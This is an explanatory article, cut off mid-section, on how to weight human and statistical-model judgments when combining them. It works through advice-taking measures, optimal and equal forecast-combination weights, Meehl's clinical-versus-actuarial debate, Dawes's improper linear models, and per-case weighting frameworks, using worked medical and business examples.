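# Optimal Reliance Weights for Combining Human and Algorithmic Decisions

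## What a reliance weight is

A reliance weight is the share, from 0 to 1, given to each judgment when a person and a statistical model judge the same case. Someone has to choose these weights in hospitals that run diagnostic software beside their doctors, banks that score loan applicants, and courts where a judge sees a computed risk of reoffending before setting bail.

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a serious infection at 60% and a model puts it at 40%. Call the doctor's judgment h, the model's judgment m, and the doctor's weight w. The combined judgment c is then

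c = w·h + (1 − w)·m

With w = 1 the hospital acts on the doctor's 60%, with w = 0 on the model's 40%, and with w = 0.5 on 50%. If the hospital starts treatment at 45%, the patient is treated only if w is at least 0.25.

This kind of sum is called a convex combination, which is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. Its result never falls outside the range between the two judgments. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity*, use the form for that reason and let the weight differ from case to case. But if the doctor and the model have both missed something and the true risk is 80%, outside that range, no value of w will produce the right answer.

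A weight of exactly 0 or 1 means that one partner decides the case alone, which researchers call deferral. If a clinic sends every blurred scan to the radiologist alone and leaves the rest to software, her weight is 1 on the blurred scans and 0 on the others.

### Three quantities with one name

The w above is a number in a formula. Someone chooses it, and a computer uses it to combine two recorded judgments. The doctor need not agree with the result or even see it. Whether w was a good choice depends only on how the combined judgments compare with what happened to the patients. Researchers also use "weight" for two other quantities, and a good deal of later disagreement comes from confusing the three.

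Psychologists who study advice work backwards from behaviour. They ask a person for an estimate, show the advice, ask for a final estimate, and infer the weight from how far the person moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice, a ratio that Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

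If the doctor starts at 60%, sees the model's 40% and settles on 54%, the ratio is (54 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.3, so she has moved three tenths of the way to the model's estimate. This ratio is the model's weight. In the notation above, w is the doctor's weight, which is 0.7.

Unlike a formula's weight, the ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 or have no value at all. If the doctor reacts against the model and moves up to 66%, the ratio is −0.3. If she overshoots to 35%, it is 1.25. When her first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. When the two are close, small changes in her final answer change the ratio greatly. If she starts at 41% and the advice is 40%, a final answer of 40% scores 1 and a final answer of 42% scores −1. Researchers often clip values outside the range to 0 or 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping may pull the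 average towards the middle and hide the advice's true influence. They also describe a variant that divides the size of the move by the sum of two distances, from the final answer to the initial one and from the final answer to the advice. This variant always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the doctor moved towards the advice or away from it. She scores about 0.19 whether she retreats to 66% or moves to about 56%.

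A yes-or-no decision, such as a diagnosis, has no distance to measure, so some researchers use the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) covers this measure among others.

Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of advice of about 0.3 from earlier research on advice in general, and about 0.54 from a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system. Both figures describe how much weight people gave to advice, but they don't show which weight would have produced the smallest errors.

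At best, the ratio measures how much a person trusts the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model a person who treats her prior opinion and a piece of advice as two noisy readings of the same quantity and weights each by how precise she believes it to be. If she thinks the advice is r times as precise as her opinion, she gives it a weight of r / (1 + r). The weight is 0.5 if she thinks the two are equally precise, and 0.3 if she thinks the advice is a little under half as precise. Her belief may be wrong. The ratio can also be 0.3 without any averaging, as when a doctor rereads the chart after seeing the model's figure and finds a laboratory result that brings her estimate down to 54%.

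The remaining sense of "weight" requires the notion of loss, the number that scores how bad a decision was. Under squared error, a doctor who says 60% about a patient who does turn out to have the infection has a loss of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and the model's 40% has a loss of 0.36. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, attach the weight to average losses and leave the judgments themselves out of the formula. They sort cases into types, suppose that the human and the algorithm each have a steady loss rate on each type, and write

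combined loss = w·(human's loss) + (1 − w)·(algorithm's loss)

This looks like the first formula but gives different answers. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 60% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, a model estimates 40%, and the truth is 50%, so each is off by ten percentage points. Averaging the two judgments with w = 0.5 gives 50%, which has no error, while averaging the two errors gives ten points.

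Donahue and colleagues assume that on each type of case the combined loss lies between the losses of the two partners, and they motivate this with a combiner who interpolates between two predictions. For the usual loss functions, a weighted average of two predictions is never worse than the worse prediction, but it can easily be better than both, as the pathologist's sample shows. A model that averages losses therefore leaves out the possibility that opposite errors cancel. In such a model, a team can beat both partners only by relying on each partner for the types of case that partner judges better.

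In the paper's example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Patients come in two equally common types, and the doctor's weight averages 0.5 in every scenario.

| Scenario | Doctor's loss (type 1 / type 2) | Algorithm's loss (type 1 / type 2) | Doctor's weight (type 1 / type 2) | Average combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
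| 1 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.45 |

In scenario 1, the doctors trust themselves most on the patients they judge least accurately, and end up less accurate overall than if they had never seen the algorithm. Scenario 2 keeps the same losses but reverses the weights. In scenario 3, the strengths of the doctors and the algorithm also differ more between the two types of patient, so well-placed weights can improve accuracy more.

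### Beating both partners

Only scenario 3 shows complementarity, meaning that the combined decisions have a lower average loss than either the doctors or the algorithm alone. Its average loss is 0.45, compared with 0.75 for the doctors and 0.5 for the algorithm. In scenario 2, the average loss is 0.53, which is lower than the doctors' but higher than the algorithm's.

It can be very easy for a team to beat the human alone. If a doctor has an average loss of 0.75 and an algorithm has a loss of 0.5, she can do it by always copying the algorithm and contribute nothing herself. To beat both, the team has to correct some of the better partner's errors without adding as much error elsewhere. Donahue and colleagues point out that beating the human alone still matters where doctors currently work alone, because a team with a loss of 0.53 improves on the doctor's 0.75. But that team is less accurate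 than the algorithm alone, so accuracy is not a reason to keep the doctor in the decision.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, treat the two comparisons as separate conditions and check them in seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians judged first, then saw an AI output, then decided. In three of the seven, clinicians with AI help did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. In a study of heart tracings, the professionals alone were right 59% of the time, a simulated AI system 70%, and the professionals with its help 66%, so the team beat the professionals but not the AI. The team fell short of the AI because professionals who kept their own reading when the AI disagreed were right 71 times and wrong 102 times.

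How much a team can outperform both partners depends a good deal on error correlation, the extent to which the human and the model tend to err in the same direction on the same cases. If the pathologist and the model both estimate 60% when the correct figure is 50%, any weighted average of their estimates is also 60%.

Calibration is different and concerns one partner's stated probabilities. They are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that of 100 patients with a stated risk of 40%, about 40 turn out to have the infection. Calibration alone is a weak reason to give a model a large weight. If 40% of the patients on a ward have the infection, a model that outputs 40% for every one of them is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's 60% may be the only information specific to this patient.

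### Meehl and the broken leg

People debated whether to rely on human judgment or formulas long before current AI. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, asked in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* whether clinicians or statistical rules predict human behaviour more accurately. Grove and Meehl later contrasted a formal method, such as an equation or an actuarial table, with an informal conclusion that a clinician reaches "in the head". In the terms above, this is a choice between w = 0 and w = 1, with no intermediate weights.

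Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes the earliest study that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the points. When the sum marked a man as unlikely to violate parole, the prediction was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. When it marked a man as likely to violate parole, the prediction was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The method won narrowly, but anyone could carry it out with a pencil. Recht also reports that a meta-analysis of 136 predictions in 2000 found mechanical rules clearly ahead of clinicians in 46% of them, roughly level in 48%, and clearly behind in fewer than 6%.

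Meehl also gave the best-known reason for doubt. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg lowers the prediction to nearly zero, while the table, which doesn't account for the injury, still gives 90%. The person's prediction should therefore get a weight of 1 that evening, regardless of the record on other Fridays.

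People who think they have spotted a broken leg, a fact that the formula lacks, are sometimes mistaken. His answer was to let them make exceptions and then check how often they were right. Recht argues that judging only by the average over many cases makes a statistical rule the best predictor almost by definition. The mathematics holds when both sides work from the same recorded data, but when the human knows something the formula lacks, which of them predicts better is still an empirical question. Campagner and colleagues turn that question into a testable condition: when the final decision follows the human against the algorithm, the human must be right more often than wrong.

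Researchers have since treated Meehl's choice as a matter of degree, but they disagree about how to set the weight. Some compute one fixed weight from the human's and the model's past errors and apply it to every case. Others give each case its own weight, either by solving an optimisation problem for that case or by using stated confidence and the type of case. A more sceptical group holds that no combining rule is safe without paired records, which are past cases where the human's judgment, the model's judgment and the true outcome are all known. They argue that only these records show how the human's and the model's errors are related.

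The disputes that arise across these positions are partly about which weight is meant. One is whether people apply the weight that a model assigns, since the weight in the formula can differ greatly from the one that the advice ratio recovers from behaviour. Another is whether past records measure the right errors, since a doctor's unaided decisions may be wrong in different cases from those she makes after seeing the model's output. A third is whether simulations predict how a deployed team performs, since a simulation has to assume some rule for mixing judgments or losses, and a working doctor may not follow it.

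## The case for one fixed weight

The simplest way to choose w is to compute it once from the size of the human's and the model's past errors and use that value for every new case. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts this way and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. The same mathematics applies when one of the two forecasters is a person.

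### The weight with the smallest squared error

Take again a pathologist and a model that both estimate what percentage of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. Suppose both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many samples. Write s_H for the spread (the standard deviation) of the pathologist's errors, s_M for the spread of the model's errors, and r for the error correlation. Because the two weights sum to one, the error of the combined estimate is the same weighted average of the two errors. Its mean squared error is

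MSE(w) = w²·s_H² + (1 − w)²·s_M² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_H·s_M

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. It passes through the model's own mean squared error at w = 0 and the pathologist's at w = 1. At the bottom of the curve the slope is zero, and solving for that point gives the Bates and Granger weight for the human:

best w = (s_M² − r·s_H·s_M) / (s_H² + s_M² − 2r·s_H·s_M)

Suppose the pathologist's errors have a spread of 10 percentage points, the model's have a spread of 8, and the correlation is 0.3. The numerator is 64 − 24 = 40 and the denominator is 100 + 64 − 48 = 116, so the pathologist's weight is 0.345. The combined estimates then have a mean squared error of 50.2, compared with 100 for the pathologist alone, 64 for the model alone, and 53.0 for an equal split.

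So the less accurate partner gets about a third of the weight, and the team's mean squared error is about a fifth lower than the model's. An inferior forecast can improve a better one, though Wallis (2011) concedes in *Combining Forecasts* that this may seem counterintuitive. He makes an exception for a forecast that is already the best possible, which should get a weight of 1.

The result depends heavily on r. The table keeps the spreads at 10 and 8 and changes only the correlation.

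| Error correlation r | Pathologist's best weight | MSE at that weight | MSE at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.345 | 50.2 | 53.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 64.0 | 73.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 60.8 | 77.0 |

At r = 0.8 the pathologist's weight falls to zero, because r·s_H then equals s_M and the numerator is zero. Above 0.8 her weight is negative. At r = 0.9, if her estimate is 60% and the model's is 50%, the best combination is −0.4·60 + 1.4·50 = 46%. This is below both estimates because the two nearly always err in the same direction and her errors are larger, so when her estimate is above the model's, both are probably too high.

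A reliance weight can't go below 0, so at r = 0.9 the hospital's best weight is 0, which means using the model alone. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller spread divided by the larger.

The derivation also assumes that the estimates are unbiased. If the pathologist overestimates by five points on average, the hospital can subtract five points from her estimates before combining them. Claeskens and colleagues equivalently add a constant to the weighted sum, which someone also has to estimate from past cases.

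### Why averaging helps

The gain comes from an identity that holds in every single case, whether or not the partners are biased:

(combined error)² = w·(human's error)² + (1 − w)·(model's error)² − w(1 − w)·(h − m)²

The squared error of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the squared errors minus w(1 − w) times the squared disagreement. If the pathologist's estimate is 60%, the model's is 40% and the truth is 50%, each estimate has a squared error of 100. With equal weights, the disagreement term is ¼·20² = 100, so the combined error is zero. If the truth is instead 80%, the squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000. The disagreement term is still 100, so the combined squared error is 900.

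In the second case the hospital would have done much better with the pathologist's estimate alone. When the partners disagree, the squared error of their averaged estimate is always smaller than the average of their squared errors, but it isn't always smaller than the better partner's. The equal split beats the better partner over many cases only if the disagreement term, a quarter of the mean squared disagreement, is larger than the error the worse partner adds to the average. With spreads of 10 and 8 and a correlation of 0.3, the average of the two mean squared errors is 82, which is 18 more than the model's 64. The mean squared disagreement is 116, and a quarter of that is 29. Since 29 is more than 18, the equal split beats the model, with a mean squared error of 82 − 29 = 53.

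The 116 is also the denominator of the weight formula. A hospital can measure it without knowing any true outcomes, because the calculation uses only the two estimates for each sample. But this measure of disagreement doesn't show which set of estimates is more accurate, so it isn't enough to determine the weight.

Donahue and colleagues' model, which averages losses and not judgments, has no disagreement term, and a constant weight there can never produce complementarity.

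### Equal weights and the cost of estimating

In practice nobody knows s_H, s_M or r. Someone has to estimate them from paired records, and the estimated weight will miss the best one by some amount. How much this matters depends on the shape of the curve near its lowest point. In the example,

MSE(w) = 50.2 + 116·(w − 0.345)²

The excess error grows with the square of the mistake in w, so small mistakes add little error. A weight that is off by 0.1 raises the mean squared error by 1.2, or about 2%, and one that is off by 0.3 raises it by 10.4.

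A hospital with n paired records can estimate w by regression. The truth minus the model's estimate should be roughly w times the gap between the pathologist's estimate and the model's, so w is the slope of a line. The variance of the estimated slope is about 50.2 / (116·n). Multiplying by 116 converts this to excess squared error, so estimating the weight adds about 50.2/n to the squared error. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give the general version, in which the added error is the best achievable mean squared error times the number of weights to estimate, divided by n. They describe this as the best case for regression.

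Equal weights need no records, but they add a fixed 2.8 to the expected error, raising it from 50.2 to 53.0. Estimating the weight from n paired records adds about 50.2/n instead, which equals 2.8 when n is roughly 18. With fewer than 18 records, the hospital should therefore expect to do better by splitting the weight equally. The estimated weight has an expected error of about 55.2 with 10 records, 51.2 with 50, and 50.5 with 200.

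The threshold of 18 records is specific to this example and depends heavily on the gap in accuracy. If the pathologist's error spread were 9 instead of 10, the best weight would be 0.42, an equal split would raise the mean squared error by only 0.7, and the hospital would need about 65 records before an estimated weight did better than an equal split. If the two spreads were identical, the best weight would be exactly 0.5 whatever the correlation, and no number of records could improve on it. But if her spread were 16, an equal split would have a mean squared error of 99.2, far worse than the 64 for the model alone, and a handful of records would be enough to show that 0.5 was the wrong weight.

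Equal weighting uses no data, but it assumes that the human and the model are about equally accurate, or at least that their errors differ enough in direction to make up for a gap in accuracy. If the human's errors have a spread of 10 and the model's have a spread of 8, the equal split beats the model alone only when the correlation between their errors, r, is below about 0.58.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, support the compromise of estimating the two error spreads but ignoring the correlation between the errors. The human's weight is then s_M² / (s_H² + s_M²), which always lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the weight is 64/164 = 0.39 and the mean squared error is 50.4, almost the lowest possible. The compromise does badly when the correlation is very high. At r = 0.9, the same weight gives a mean squared error of 73.3, which is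 worse than the hospital would get from the model alone.

Estimating the weight can also make the combined forecast worse. Claeskens and colleagues show that when the weight is uncertain, the combined forecast can be biased even if both original forecasts are unbiased. The bias equals the covariance between the weight and the difference between the two forecasts. They expect some covariance in most applications, because people typically estimate the weights and the forecasts from the same data. Setting a weight using the cases on which the model was trained is therefore risky, since the model will usually look more accurate on those cases than on new ones. Claeskens and colleagues conclude that a combination with estimated "optimal" weights may not beat equal weights, or even the individual forecasts.

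### Dawes and the flat maximum

Psychologists found something similar when they weighted test scores. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to fit the outcome as well as possible, as in regression, and "improper" if they are chosen any other way. An improper model's weights might be equal, based on someone's intuition, or random.

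One of Dawes's examples concerns graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The faculty rated 111 of them some years after admission. Dawes tried to predict the ratings from a graduate entrance test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. He put the three predictors on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated 0.48 with the faculty's ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for regression weights, tested on students not used to set them, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. The committee's figure is shaky because it rests on only 23 students.

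The table gives this result alongside those from two other data sets that Dawes reports. The last three columns show correlations between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
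| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression beat equal weights only on the psychiatric patients, where it had 78 cases per predictor. Dawes says that regression weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. The Illinois students supplied only nine. The Oregon students supplied 37, but the regression weights came from only half of them, or about 18 per predictor, which is close to the point where Dawes expects the two methods to perform equally well.

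Dawes attributes the success of equal weights to what von Winterfeldt and Edwards call a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones produce almost the same output. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes and a colleague also tested models with random weights of the correct sign, and these predicted about as well as models fitted to the judges' own behaviour.

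Dawes's weights apply to predictors such as test scores, not to a human judge, so his data support weighting those predictors equally but not including the human's judgment among them. The judges came last in every row, which on its face is an argument for giving the human no weight (w = 0). Dawes limits that argument to cases where the judge and the formula use the same recorded variables, so it doesn't rule out a person who knows something the formula doesn't, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

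### Half model, half manager

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, looked for that kind of extra knowledge in business. They compared managers, simple statistical models and combinations of the two in five forecasting situations, using a method designed to isolate the manager's intuition. The combination beat either alone in all five. On average it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, by 0.09 over the better single input, a gain of 16%. The better input must therefore have explained a little over half of the variation.

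They then assessed the rule in their subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager". The gain of 0.09 supports combining the two forecasts but doesn't show that half is the best share. But if the curve is as flat as in the pathologist's example, half is a reasonable choice for a firm with few past forecasts, as long as the manager is not much worse than the model.

Wallis shows how much accuracy an average can lose even when both partners use their information perfectly. He takes up Granger's 1989 argument, in which forecasters share public information and each also has some private information. Suppose public sales data point to 300 units next month. The manager knows a local festival will add 50 units, so she forecasts 350. The model has detected a trend in web searches that will add 30, so it forecasts 330. If the two effects are independent and add up, the best forecast is 380, but every weighted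 average lies between 330 and 350.

Averaging dilutes the private information of both the manager and the model but counts the public information in full. Granger's remedy is to add their two forecasts and subtract the forecast based on public information alone, which gives 350 + 330 − 300 = 380. The firm therefore needs to know that third forecast. This method also doesn't treat the reliance weight as a share between 0 and 1, because the manager's and the model's forecasts each count fully.

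### The forecast combination puzzle

Economic forecasters have repeatedly found that simple combinations of forecasts, such as equally weighted averages, outperform sophisticated ones in practice. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). It is puzzling because equal weights ignore what is known about each forecaster's past accuracy.

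Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of research and find wide agreement that simple schemes are hard to beat. In an early forecasting competition with 1,001 time series, the simple average outperformed the individual methods. In the more recent M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series, and the median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, Timmermann, Genre and colleagues found that few weighting schemes beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment, but found stronger evidence of improvement for inflation.

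Elliott and Liao compared a simple average with estimated weights on forecasts of real GDP made between 1968 and 2019. They used every group of three forecasters who had all made predictions for more than 40 of the same periods, 6,648 groups in total. On periods that hadn't been used to set the weights, the average did better in about half of the groups. That is a poor result for weights that are supposed to be optimal, but it doesn't show that averaging is better.

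Estimation error is the most common explanation for why equal weights beat estimated ones, and Smith and Wallis supported it with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. Elliott and Liao point out that it can't be the whole explanation. Estimating two weights from 40 periods adds only about 5% to the lowest achievable error, so equal weights can win only if the best weights would improve on them very little. This was often true in their data, where the forecasters had similar error variances and the errors of every pair were positively correlated. Wang and colleagues note more generally that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the true value, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods.

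*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* adds that the process generating the data can change, so weights estimated from past errors may no longer suit new ones. A hospital would face the same problem if the supplier updated the model after the weight was set.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers another explanation, based on the tests that researchers use. When two combinations of the same forecasts differ only in their weights, the uncertainty in the forecasts can easily hide the effect of the weights. In the pathologist's example, if the errors are normally distributed, the hospital would need about 300 test cases before the gap between 53.0 and 50.2 was twice its standard error. On this account, many studies that found no benefit from better weights could not have detected a benefit of that size.

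The puzzle is weaker evidence for equal weights with a human and a model than with a panel of economists. Combining 20 forecasts requires estimating 19 weights, but combining two requires estimating only one. Economists who read the same statistics also tend to be about equally accurate, which makes an equal split close to the best weight. A doctor and a diagnostic model can differ much more in accuracy. A hospital with a few hundred paired records and reason to think one of the two is clearly more accurate has little to gain from weighting them equally.

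### Yes-or-no votes

All of this applies to numerical estimates. Many decisions are yes-or-no, and a fixed weight helps much less with those.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action, such as three department heads who manage a firm. If a member is right with probability p, the best weight for that member's vote is proportional to the log-odds of being right:

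weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The group adds up the weights on each side and takes the heavier side. The formula follows from the rules of probability. If the two answers start out equally likely, an independent vote from someone who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of the answer they chose by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each further independent vote multiplies the odds again, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* lists the conditions for this result, which are that the members vote independently, have identical preferences and face two symmetric alternatives.

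Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and a model 85%. Their log-odds of being right are 1.39 and 1.73. Dividing each by the total gives the doctor a weight of 0.44 and the model 0.56. Although these weights are close, the rule always gives the model's answer. When the two agree, the weights don't matter, and when they disagree, the model's vote is heavier. The rule is therefore right 85% of the time, the same as the model alone.

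With two voters this holds even if their errors are correlated. Whenever they disagree, one of them is right. The share of all cases in which only the model is right is always 5 percentage points (85% − 80%) larger than the share in which only the doctor is right. So a fixed rule can't do better than to follow the more accurate of the two.

The doctor's vote is still informative. If the errors are independent, the doctor and the model agree in 71% of cases, and their shared answer is right about 96% of the time. In the other 29%, the model is right only 59% of the time, so a hospital could send those cases to another reader. If the new reader is right 75% of the time (log-odds of 1.10), she and the doctor together outweigh the model, and the three of them are right about 90% of the time. If she is right only 55% of the time, the model still outweighs the two of them together. *Conditions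 for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* shows when the best rule is a simple majority of the whole group and when it is a majority of only the most competent members. In a pair with unequal accuracy, the best rule is to follow the more accurate member.

Symmetry between the alternatives is a strong requirement in medicine. Suppose that a doctor and a model never raise false alarms, but each independently misses 30% of the patients who have a disease. If the hospital treats everyone flagged by either the doctor or the model, it misses only 9%. It can do this with equal weights by coding yes as 1 and no as 0 and treating any patient whose average is above 0.4. The gain comes from the low cut-off, which lets a single yes decide the case. Changing the weights from 0.5 each to 0.55 and 0.45 would not change any of these decisions.

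If the partners report probabilities instead of votes, a fixed weight can let either of them prevail. For example, the doctor's estimate might have a weight of 0.4 and the model's 0.6, with treatment given when the combined risk is above 50%. If the doctor's estimate is 90% and the model's is 45%, the combined risk is 63%, so the doctor prevails and the patient is treated. If the doctor's estimate is 55% and the model's is 20%, the combined risk is 34%, so the model prevails and the patient is not treated. As votes, these two cases would be identical, with a yes from the doctor and a no from the model.

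## The case for a separate weight on each decision

A fixed weight gives the human the same share in every case, including the Friday when Professor Glotz has a broken leg. A hospital that could tell which patients the doctor judges well and which the model judges well could set the weight for each patient, and so lose less of the information each provides. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, by Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (final version 2023), gives the most general statement of this idea.

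The reasons people and models err differently can be grouped by how each defines the task, what information it gets, how it processes that information and what it can output. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks, which is hard to record in a database. A model can pick up small differences between numbers that people miss. One hospital tool predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need, which led to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. Doctors think about need more directly. People also give different answers to the same question on different days, while a standard model doesn't.

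Most of these differences matter more in some cases than in others. A doctor can learn a lot about some illnesses from a patient's appearance and almost nothing about others, and past costs understate the needs of some patients more than those of others. A single weight for all cases has to be a compromise.

### The optimisation problem

Give each case i its own weight w_i for the human, between 0 and 1. The combined judgment is the same sum as before:

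c_i = w_i·h_i + (1 − w_i)·m_i

The problem is to choose the weights w_1 to w_n so that the decisions as a whole score as well as possible on an evaluation function F. In the paper's first two simulations, the best score is the lowest mean squared error. F can also include goals that neither partner was pursuing. An earlier version of the paper, *A Unifying Framework for Combining Complementary Strengths of Humans and ML* (2022), gives the example of a treatment decision where F counts the cost of the doctor's time as well as the patient's health.

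Setting all the weights equal gives a fixed weight, and setting each weight to 0 or 1 gives deferral, where either the human or the algorithm decides each case. The best case-by-case weights can therefore never score worse than the best fixed weight or the best deferral rule on the same cases. This is the strongest argument for the framework, but it only applies to the cases used to choose the weights.

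The 2022 version specifies that an independent third party combines the two judgments and that the human never sees the model's. According to the paper, this makes sense only where the two judgments are comparable and equally credible, as in radiology or image classification.

### Two measures of the weights

Once someone has found the best weights, Rastogi and colleagues use two measures to describe them. Across-case complementarity is the variance of the weights, so it is high when the human dominates some cases and the model dominates others. Within-case complementarity is high when both contribute to the same case. If w̄ is the average weight, the measures are

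across = average of (w_i − w̄)²

within = 1 − average of (2w_i − 1)²

The quantity 2w_i − 1 is the gap between the human's weight and the model's. The across-case measure can reach 0.25 and the within-case measure can reach 1. The first three rows below are the paper's examples, each with four equally likely cases. The fourth row is a mixture of averaging and deferral.

| Human's weight on the four cases | Within-case | Across-case |
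|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the model decides every case. In the second, each partner decides two cases alone, so every weight is 0.5 away from the average and the across-case value is 0.5² = 0.25. In the third, the human's weight is 0.3 and the model's is 0.7 in every case. The gap between them is 0.4, which gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The across-case value is 0 because the weights never vary. The 2022 version gave across-case values of 0.75 for the second row and 0.84 for the third, which the published version corrects to 0.25 and 0.

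The two measures are less independent than they look. Expanding the squares gives

within = 4·w̄·(1 − w̄) − 4·across

so for a given average weight, one measure can rise only if the other falls. If the human and the model are equally good and the average weight is 0.5, the within-case measure is just 1 minus four times the across-case measure. A chart that shows one going up and the other going down then contains one finding, not two.

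Neither measure shows whether the team does well. Rastogi and colleagues say the second and third examples both demonstrate complementarity, but their definition also requires the combined decisions to score better than the human's and the model's, which can't be determined from the weights alone. In Donahue and colleagues' example, the across-case value is higher for the doctors who trusted themselves on the wrong patients (0.16) than for the team that beat both partners (0.06).

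### Three simulations

The paper then uses artificial cases to examine which kind of combination suits which kind of difference between the partners. Each case has ten features drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is the sum of the features plus random noise with variance 1. The features could be, for example, ten test results that each raise or lower a patient's severity score.

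In the simulations, one linear regression stands in for the human and another serves as the model. Each learns from 8,000 training cases using the information available to it. The best weights and the two measures are then computed on 2,000 separate test cases. Each of the first two simulations was repeated 200 times.

The first simulation varies how much information the partners share. When they share no features, each has five of its own. When they share eight, each has one of its own. As the overlap grew, the across-case measure rose and the within-case measure fell, and the combined loss was below both partners' losses throughout. The authors conclude that partners who know different things should both contribute to each case, while partners who know mostly the same things may do better to divide the cases between them. (A sentence in the paper's text has this the wrong way round, but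 the caption under the chart and the trends that the authors report both support this version.)

In the second simulation, the human has nine features and the model has only the tenth. The model receives that feature's true value with probability α and a zero otherwise, so at α = 0 the model has no information. As α rose from 0 to 1, the across-case measure hardly changed, the within-case measure rose linearly, and the combined loss fell. The paper attributes the flat across-case measure to the human's large contribution at every α, and interprets the rising within-case measure as a sign that blending in the model's judgment becomes more useful as the model's information improves.

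The third simulation gives the partners different goals. The model minimises the ordinary mean squared error. The human minimises a distorted version, based on the finding in prospect theory that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Each squared error gets a multiplier v, which depends on a parameter b for the strength of the distortion. With the paper's other parameter at 0.5, the setting used in its charts, the formula simplifies to

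v = 1 + 4(1 − b)(3q² − 3q + 0.5)

where q runs from 0 to 1 across the cases. If b = 1, every multiplier is 1 and the two goals are identical. If b = 0.2, the cases at either end count 2.6 times and those in the middle only 0.2 times. The team's score is a weighted average of the two goals, and the authors vary that weight too. These results average only five runs.

At b = 1 both measures were close to zero, as expected when the partners have the same goal and learn from the same data. At other values of b, the across-case measure was fairly high, the within-case measure was low, and the team scored better than either partner. The paper therefore recommends deferral when goals differ. It calls this somewhat unintuitive, because the team's best decisions don't blend the partners' judgments even though its goal blends their goals.

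### The best weight depends on the outcome

To see what these results are worth, consider how anyone would find the best weight for a single case. Under squared error, the loss is zero if the combined judgment equals the outcome y. Solving w·h + (1 − w)·m = y gives

best w = (y − m) / (h − m)

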